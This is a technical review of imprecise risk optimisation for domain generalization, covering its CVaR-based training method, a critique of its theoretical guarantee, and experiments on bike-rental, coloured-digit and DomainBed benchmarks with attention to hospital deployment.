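Here is a small invented example of such a model. Suppose y = x in three quarters of the domains and y = −x in the rest, the average of x² is 1 in every domain, and the model predicts θx with a squared loss. For λ = 0, the best slope θ is 0.5, which gives a risk of 0.25 in the common domains and 2.25 in the rare ones. For λ = 1, the best slope is 0, which gives a risk of 1 everywhere. As λ increases from 0, the best slope is 1 − 0.5/(1 − λ) until it reaches 0 at λ = 0.5, and it stays at 0 from there. The augmented model is h(x, λ) = θ(λ) · x, where θ(λ) is the best slope for each λ.

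Real problems have no such formula, so a neural network has to learn how predictions should depend on λ. In the simplest design, a second network, called a hypernetwork, computes the weights of the prediction network from λ. For networks with several layers, Singh and colleagues use FiLM layers, which rescale and shift the intermediate values by amounts that depend on λ.

### Training for every λ at once

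For each λ, the objective is to make CVaR_λ low for the model h(·, λ). The learner therefore has infinitely many objectives but only one set of parameters. Brault and colleagues in 2019 and Dosovitskiy and Djolonga in 2020 had already trained networks for a continuum of objectives. They fixed a probability distribution Q over the objectives, for example a uniform one, and minimised the average objective under Q.

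Singh and colleagues prove that if a single augmented model in the class is optimal for every λ, then any Q that covers all values of λ leads to an optimal model for each. A limited network, however, may improve for one λ only by getting worse for another, and then Q determines which operators benefit.

They reject a fixed uniform Q because, following Walley, they regard it as a precise judgement that all values of λ are equally likely, which is different from not knowing what the operator will want. Training with it can also make the model worse for one operator to make it better for another. They therefore look for Pareto improvements, changes that lower the objective for at least one λ and raise it for none. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model in the class improves on it in this way.

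Imprecise risk optimisation (IRO) searches for these improvements through the gradients of the objectives. A gradient points in the direction in which an objective rises fastest, so a small step against it lowers that objective. Each round of IRO has four steps:

1. Sample m values of λ.
2. For each value, compute the model's risk on every training domain, combine the risks into CVaR_λ, and find the gradient.
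3. Find the weighting of the gradients whose average v has the smallest norm, which means the shortest length.
4. Move the parameters a small step against v.

For instance, suppose there are two objectives and two parameters, with gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1). A uniform weighting gives (1.5, 1). A step of size s against it lowers the first objective by about 7s but raises the second by about 0.5s. The shortest weighted average of the gradients is (0, 1), with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and a step against it lowers both objectives by about s. IRO gives up most of the gain for the first operator to avoid harming the second.

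In general, if v is the shortest average, its inner product with every gradient is at least ‖v‖², so a small enough step lowers every objective unless v is zero. When it is, the gradients cancel under some weighting and IRO stops. The model is then Pareto stationary, which is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality. The method extends the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, which Désidéri published in 2012 for a finite number of objectives.

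The software only approximates this procedure. It looks for the weighting among the Beta distributions, a two-parameter family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. The proof requires mixing the best weighting with one concentrated on a single λ, and the result is generally not a Beta distribution. The theorem also assumes smooth objectives, but CVaR has kinks where two domains swap places in the order of risks. The guarantee that no λ loses out is therefore exact only for the ideal method.

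IRO still makes some implicit choices between operators. There are usually many Pareto optimal models, some better for cautious operators and others for bold ones. The starting parameters and the path determine which one IRO stops near. Its updates are designed to avoid making any operator worse off along the way.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Proposition 4.2 of the paper concerns an operator whose preferred value, λ_op, the learner does not know. The learner samples m values of λ from a fixed distribution Q, has n examples from each training domain, and minimises the average of the m objectives. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting model's aggregated risk at λ_op exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

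2M · [ √( log(6/δ′) / (2n) ) + √( log(6/δ′) / (2m(1 − q)(1 − qᵐ)) ) ]

where δ′ = (δ − qᵐ)/(1 − qᵐ). The number q lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller if Q often produces values near λ_op, and δ has to be larger than qᵐ. The bound shrinks at the order n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many examples per domain and four times as many values of λ. With M = 1, δ = 0.05, n = 10,000 and an assumed q of 0.9, it is about 0.34 for m = 1,000 and 0.06 for m = 100,000.

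The proposition assumes a fixed Q, as do the earlier methods that Singh and colleagues criticise, so it does not quite describe IRO. IRO changes the weighting in every round and may stop at a model that does not minimise the average under any fixed weighting.

It also assumes that the aggregator is linear, so that averaging two risk profiles averages their scores, but CVaR is not linear. The profiles (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) both score 0.55 at λ = 0.5, but their average, (0.45, 0.25, 0.25, 0.45), scores 0.45. The proof uses linearity to show that the score computed from a finite sample is right on average. With CVaR, that score tends to be too high. Suppose two domains both have a true risk of 0.5, and each sample estimate is independently 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. CVaR at λ = 0.5 is then the larger estimate, which averages 0.55. This gap in the proof looks repairable,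 because CVaR never changes by more than the largest error in any one domain's risk.

A more serious problem is that the bound contains no term for the size of the model class, unlike the textbook bound for ERM. Suppose the class includes a model that memorises the training examples and is wrong everywhere else. Its training loss is 0, so the learner may pick it, but its risk can be 1 however large n is. The proof uses an inequality that holds for one model fixed in advance, but it needs one that holds for all candidates simultaneously. A sufficiently flexible model could also do well at the m sampled values of λ and badly at λ_op. This is less likely in practice if the network changes smoothly with λ, but the proposition does not require smoothness.

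Even a corrected version would cover only the training domains. The aggregated risk combines the true risks on domains where the learner already has data, and the number of domains d does not appear in the bound. If a new domain is a mixture of the old ones, its risk cannot exceed CVaR at λ = 1, so a bound on that CVaR also applies to the new domain. For any other domain, the bound guarantees nothing. The 2013 theorem, though flawed, had a term for the number of domains because the meta-distribution connected old domains with new ones. Eastwood and colleagues keep that connection and bound the share of new domains on which a model does well, although they need many training domains to make the bound tight.

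## Experiments, limits and use in deployment

The theory behind IRO guarantees little about new domains, so the case for using it there depends on experiments. Singh and colleagues ran three experiments, on simulated data, bike rentals and coloured digits.

### Regret over all levels of caution

An operator does worse with a model that the learner trained for a different level of caution. Singh and colleagues measure this shortfall as regret, the model's CVaR at the operator's λ minus the CVaR of a model trained for exactly that λ. The maximum regret is the largest such difference over all λ. If models A and B from the earlier table were the only ones available, A's maximum regret would be 0.4, because a fully cautious operator would get a score of 0.8 from A instead of 0.4 from B. B's maximum regret would be 0.05, at λ = 0. An augmented model that behaved like A for λ below 1/6 and like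 B above it would have zero regret.

The bike data consist of 17,379 hourly records, and the task is to predict the number of rentals from features such as the weather. Singh and colleagues split the records into eight domains by season and year, then trained on the four seasons of the first year and tested on those of the second.

| Training method | Maximum regret (± standard error) |
|---|---|
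| Average case (λ = 0) | 4.81 ± 0.27 |
| Worst case (λ = 1) | 0.66 ± 0.01 |
| Augmented model, uniform weights on λ | 0.72 ± 0.13 |
| IRO | 0.42 ± 0.08 |

An ordinary worst-case model achieves most of the improvement over average-case training. IRO leads the augmented model with uniform weights by about two standard errors, based on five repetitions on the same eight domains. At high λ, IRO even beat the models trained for that λ. Singh and colleagues explain that CVaR leaves out the low-risk domains at such levels, so it has less data to learn from, while IRO shares its parameters across all levels.

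The simulation used 250 training and 250 test domains in which y is a slope times x plus noise, with the slope close to 1 in some domains and close to −1 in others. IRO had a maximum regret of 0.87, compared with 2.01 for worst-case and 6.18 for average-case training. In a second comparison on the same kind of data, IRO scored 0.56 and uniform weights scored 0.94. The paper does not explain why IRO's figure changed from 0.87 to 0.56.

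The description of the data does not fit the results either. Under that description, both groups of slopes are equally likely, so with a squared loss the best slope is close to 0 for both the average and the worst case. Average-case training should therefore have had very little regret, but it had the most.

### A stable clue and a changing one

The third test uses a coloured version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model has to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but the labels are noisy, so the shape of a digit gives the right answer in only 75 per cent of cases in every domain. Each digit is also red or green, and the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. In domain e, a share e of the red digits and a share 1 − e of the green digits have a positive label. Red digits are therefore all negative at e = 0 and all positive at e = 1.

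Seven of the ten training domains have an e of at most 0.14, so red usually means negative there. The other three have values of 0.58, 0.7 and 0.99. Singh and colleagues describe the ten values as a sample from Beta(0.9, 1), which they call long-tailed. That distribution is nearly uniform and would produce such a lopsided sample about three times in 10,000. The test is better understood as using one chosen set of domains, most of which have a low e.

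They compared IRO with several fixed models. GroupDRO minimises the risk on the worst training domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. V-REx adds a penalty on the variance of the risks between domains. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Unlike before, "regret" here means the largest gap to the best possible accuracy over eleven test domains from e = 0 to e = 1.

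| Method | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 | 71.7 |
| GroupDRO | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 | 45.9 |
| IRM | 72.0 | 69.7 | 67.7 | 32.3 |
| V-REx | 72.7 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 31.5 |
| IRO | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 29.7 |
| Grey digits (shape only) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Best possible | 100 | 75 | 100 | 0 |

These regrets are calculated from the accuracies printed in the paper. The paper's regret column lists 72.7 for ERM, 46.9 for GroupDRO and 27.9 for the grey digits. Those values must be errors, but the ranking is the same with either set.

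ERM relies on colour and fails when the colour rule reverses. IRM relies mostly on shape and does about equally well everywhere. IRO nearly matches ERM at e = 0 and is slightly better than IRM at e = 1. Unlike the fixed models, however, IRO requires the user to know which kind of test domain to expect, because λ is set to 0 for domains that resemble the majority and close to 1 for the rest.

A fair comparison would give the same information to someone with two ordinary models, who could use ERM for e up to 0.4 and GroupDRO from 0.5 upwards. Calculated from the published accuracies, the largest gap for this pair is 24.5 points, compared with 29.7 for IRO. IRO does better in the middle of the range and the pair does better at the upper end, and their averages over the eleven domains are almost equal, at 74.7 and 74.4 per cent. On this test, IRO's advantage is the convenience of one model with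 a continuous setting rather than higher accuracy.

The Pareto step seems to help. An augmented model trained with uniform weights on λ had a regret of 31.7, only two points more than IRO, but its average accuracy was 3.4 points lower. Most of the difference comes from domains where colour is a weak predictor of the label.

### When no training domain reverses the rule

In an appendix, Singh and colleagues report a harder version of the experiment, with only two training domains (e = 0.1 and e = 0.2) and a test at e = 0.9. IRO with λ = 1 reached 28.4 per cent, about the same as ERM's 27.9.

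This happens because CVaR can only reweight the training domains. A model that uses colour has risks of 0.1 and 0.2 on the two training domains, while one that uses shape has a risk of 0.25 on both. The colour model is better in each domain and therefore under every mixture of them, so an operator gets it at every value of λ, even the most cautious. At e = 0.9, which is not a mixture of the training domains, the colour model's risk is 0.9 and the shape model's is still 0.25.

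Singh and colleagues repaired this by adding the V-REx penalty:

score = CVaR_λ + λ · (variance of the risks between domains)

This raised IRO's accuracy to 71.4 per cent, close to the 73.5 per cent of a model trained on grey digits. The penalty favours the shape model because that model's risk is the same in both domains. But with the weight as printed, the penalty looks too weak. The colour model's risks of 0.1 and 0.2 have a variance of only 0.0025, so at λ = 1 it would score 0.2025 and still beat the shape model's 0.25. The experiment presumably used a much larger weight.

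The result also depends on how training starts. V-REx without IRO reached 71.6 per cent after an initial phase of ERM but 55.2 per cent from a random start. IRO with the penalty reached 71.4 per cent from a random start but 65.4 per cent after ERM. Singh and colleagues report the better result for each method, but a learner could not identify the better start without data from the test domain.

More fundamentally, the repair adds the assumption that equal risk across the training domains indicates a reliable clue. This is true of the coloured digits by design. In a hospital, a useful symptom may be more reliable in some patient groups than in others, and the penalty would discourage the model from using it. The engineer must decide on such a penalty during training, so the operator no longer makes the whole choice.

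### How hard ordinary training is to beat

In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a set of image collections and common testing rules. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), it showed that carefully tuned ERM can match or beat many specialised methods. The table shows average accuracies on new domains for two of the collections. The figures for PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) come from a compilation by Yeom and colleagues, and those for DomainNet (six styles of image) come from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

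| Method | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 40.9 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 41.5 |
| MMD | 84.6 | 23.4 |
| IRM | 83.5 | 33.9 |
| GroupDRO | 84.4 | 33.3 |

MMD is the method here most similar to DICA, since it penalises distances between the domains' kernel mean embeddings inside a neural network. Its margin of error on DomainNet is as high as 14 points for individual styles, which suggests that some training runs failed. CORAL, which matches the variances and correlations of features across domains, did slightly better than ERM.

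The GroupDRO results are relevant to IRO because GroupDRO has the same goal as IRO at λ = 1, which is to protect against the worst training domain. GroupDRO was less accurate than ERM on all ten held-out domains, including the hardest in each collection, so this protection did not improve accuracy on the hardest new domains.

Nastl and Hardt presented evidence against a related idea in their 2024 paper, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*. Singh and colleagues cite it when they argue that a feature can be useful in new domains without being invariant. A later causal method, from *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), was the most accurate on three image collections when the underlying network was frozen. In a test on PACS photographs where the whole network was trained, however, its accuracy was 95.0 per cent, against 95.1 for ERM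 and 95.2 for IRM.

Much of this work now starts from networks already trained on huge data sets. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested a dozen approaches on a version of CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. Without further training, CLIP averaged 71.5 per cent accuracy on five DomainBed collections. Further training lowered this to 65.5 with ERM and 65.0 with CORAL. The best method, which keeps the network close to its original state, reached 78.1, and a model that had also trained on the target domains reached 86.8.

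These averages combine images with very different results. On images that CLIP had linked only weakly to the right label before the extra training, the best result was 57.2 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for training on the target. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the network learned in its original training. That training may have included the target images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the same possibility and finds the usual test collections too easy for large models. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in a new hospital.

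The most extensive recent comparison is by Dong and colleagues, who trained 7,402 networks with ERM and eight specialised methods. The tasks combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, and most of the networks were pretrained. Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal. That is fair for sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6 per cent and ERM 65.6, but it understates the gains in diagnosing motor faults (78.2 against 69.9 per cent) and in some tests on kitchen videos (about five points). However, the method that did best on most of the kitchen tests came last on the motors, below ERM, so the learner would need to know in advance which method suits the new domain.

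None of these comparisons includes DICA or IRO, but they show that both should be judged against a well-tuned ERM model on a strong pretrained network. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that well-tuned ERM competes with most specialised methods in medicine too, and that most published results still come from testing on held-out data from the training source. Pretraining is not always enough, however. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026), fine-tuning a medical network whose features were already stable across domains did not make it generalize to new ones.

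### Setting λ in a hospital

IRO takes more computation to train than an ordinary model. Each round needs gradients for m values of λ, so the extra computation grows in proportion to m, while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√m. A learner who expects operators to want only two or three levels of caution could train a separate model for each.

Choosing λ is the harder problem. Singh and colleagues assume that operators know their risk aversion, and name this as one of the method's two main limitations, along with the computation it requires. They suggest λ = 0 for an operator who expects data like the majority of the training domains, and a value near 1 for one who expects something different. The two-domain test shows that the second suggestion is risky, because a high λ protects against difficult domains in the training data, and new data may differ from the training data in other ways.

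The parameter λ also cannot express every kind of local knowledge. In the coloured-digit test, the high-risk domains were also the unusual ones, so a cautious user and a user who knew the setting would choose the same value. But if a hospital resembles a rare domain where prediction is easy, no value of λ singles out that domain.

A value of λ is hard to interpret without the risks behind it. For models A and B, the preference changes at λ = 1/6, which a doctor could not guess. It would help to show the doctor the model's error rate on each training hospital at several values of λ, with a description of those hospitals' patients. A hospital with some labelled cases of its own could also measure the accuracy at each setting. With 100 cases, the standard error is at most five percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 28 per cent from 70 but not 70 from 73. This would be a modest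 form of adaptation, and would replace part of the judgement about caution with evidence.

Singh and colleagues expect that asking operators about their preferences may yield a probability distribution over λ instead of one value. The operator would then need another rule to get a single prediction. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses a setting that is easier to tie to data. The setting determines how well a model must explain the training data, relative to the best model, to be included, and the included models are used to build a credal set for each input. This covers uncertainty from limited data, but not uncertainty about whether the next hospital differs from those in the training data.

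### Later work and the link to language models

Several later papers address parts of these problems. *Credal Learning Theory*, by Caprio and colleagues (2024), derives error bounds for learning under a credal set, the kind of guarantee that IRO's theory lacks for new domains. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), which Muandet co-wrote, extends two-sample tests, which check whether two samples share a distribution, to sets of distributions. Such tests might help a hospital check whether its data fit the mixtures that λ can protect against. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) concerns distances between imprecise descriptions of uncertainty. In 2025, Muandet also listed a paper under review on eliciting truthful imprecise forecasts, a problem similar to getting an operator to state a level of caution.

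His group still studies invariance. His publications listed by CISPA include *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2025) and *When Shift Happens - Confounding Is to Blame* (2026). Confounding means that a hidden factor influences both X and Y, as the local conditions missing from the census tables might.

In a September 2026 interview with Theobald, Muandet described a skin-cancer detector trained on images from a single hospital, which may be overconfident on images of other skin tones or from other cameras. He wants systems that answer "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient. IRO does not do this, since it returns a prediction for every λ. An operator could compare the predictions at several settings and treat disagreement as a warning. But in the two-domain digit test, colour is the better clue at every λ, so the predictions would mostly agree and still be wrong.

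In an April 2025 lecture, Muandet extended the separation of learner and operator to foundation models (large general-purpose models that one organisation trains and others fine-tune) and to the alignment of language models, but his slides don't develop either link. Applying IRO in these settings would first require deciding what counts as a domain and how to measure risk on it, which is much less obvious for a general-purpose assistant than for a blood test. He also pointed to principal-agent models and games with incomplete information, two tools from economics that deal with parties who have different goals or know different things.
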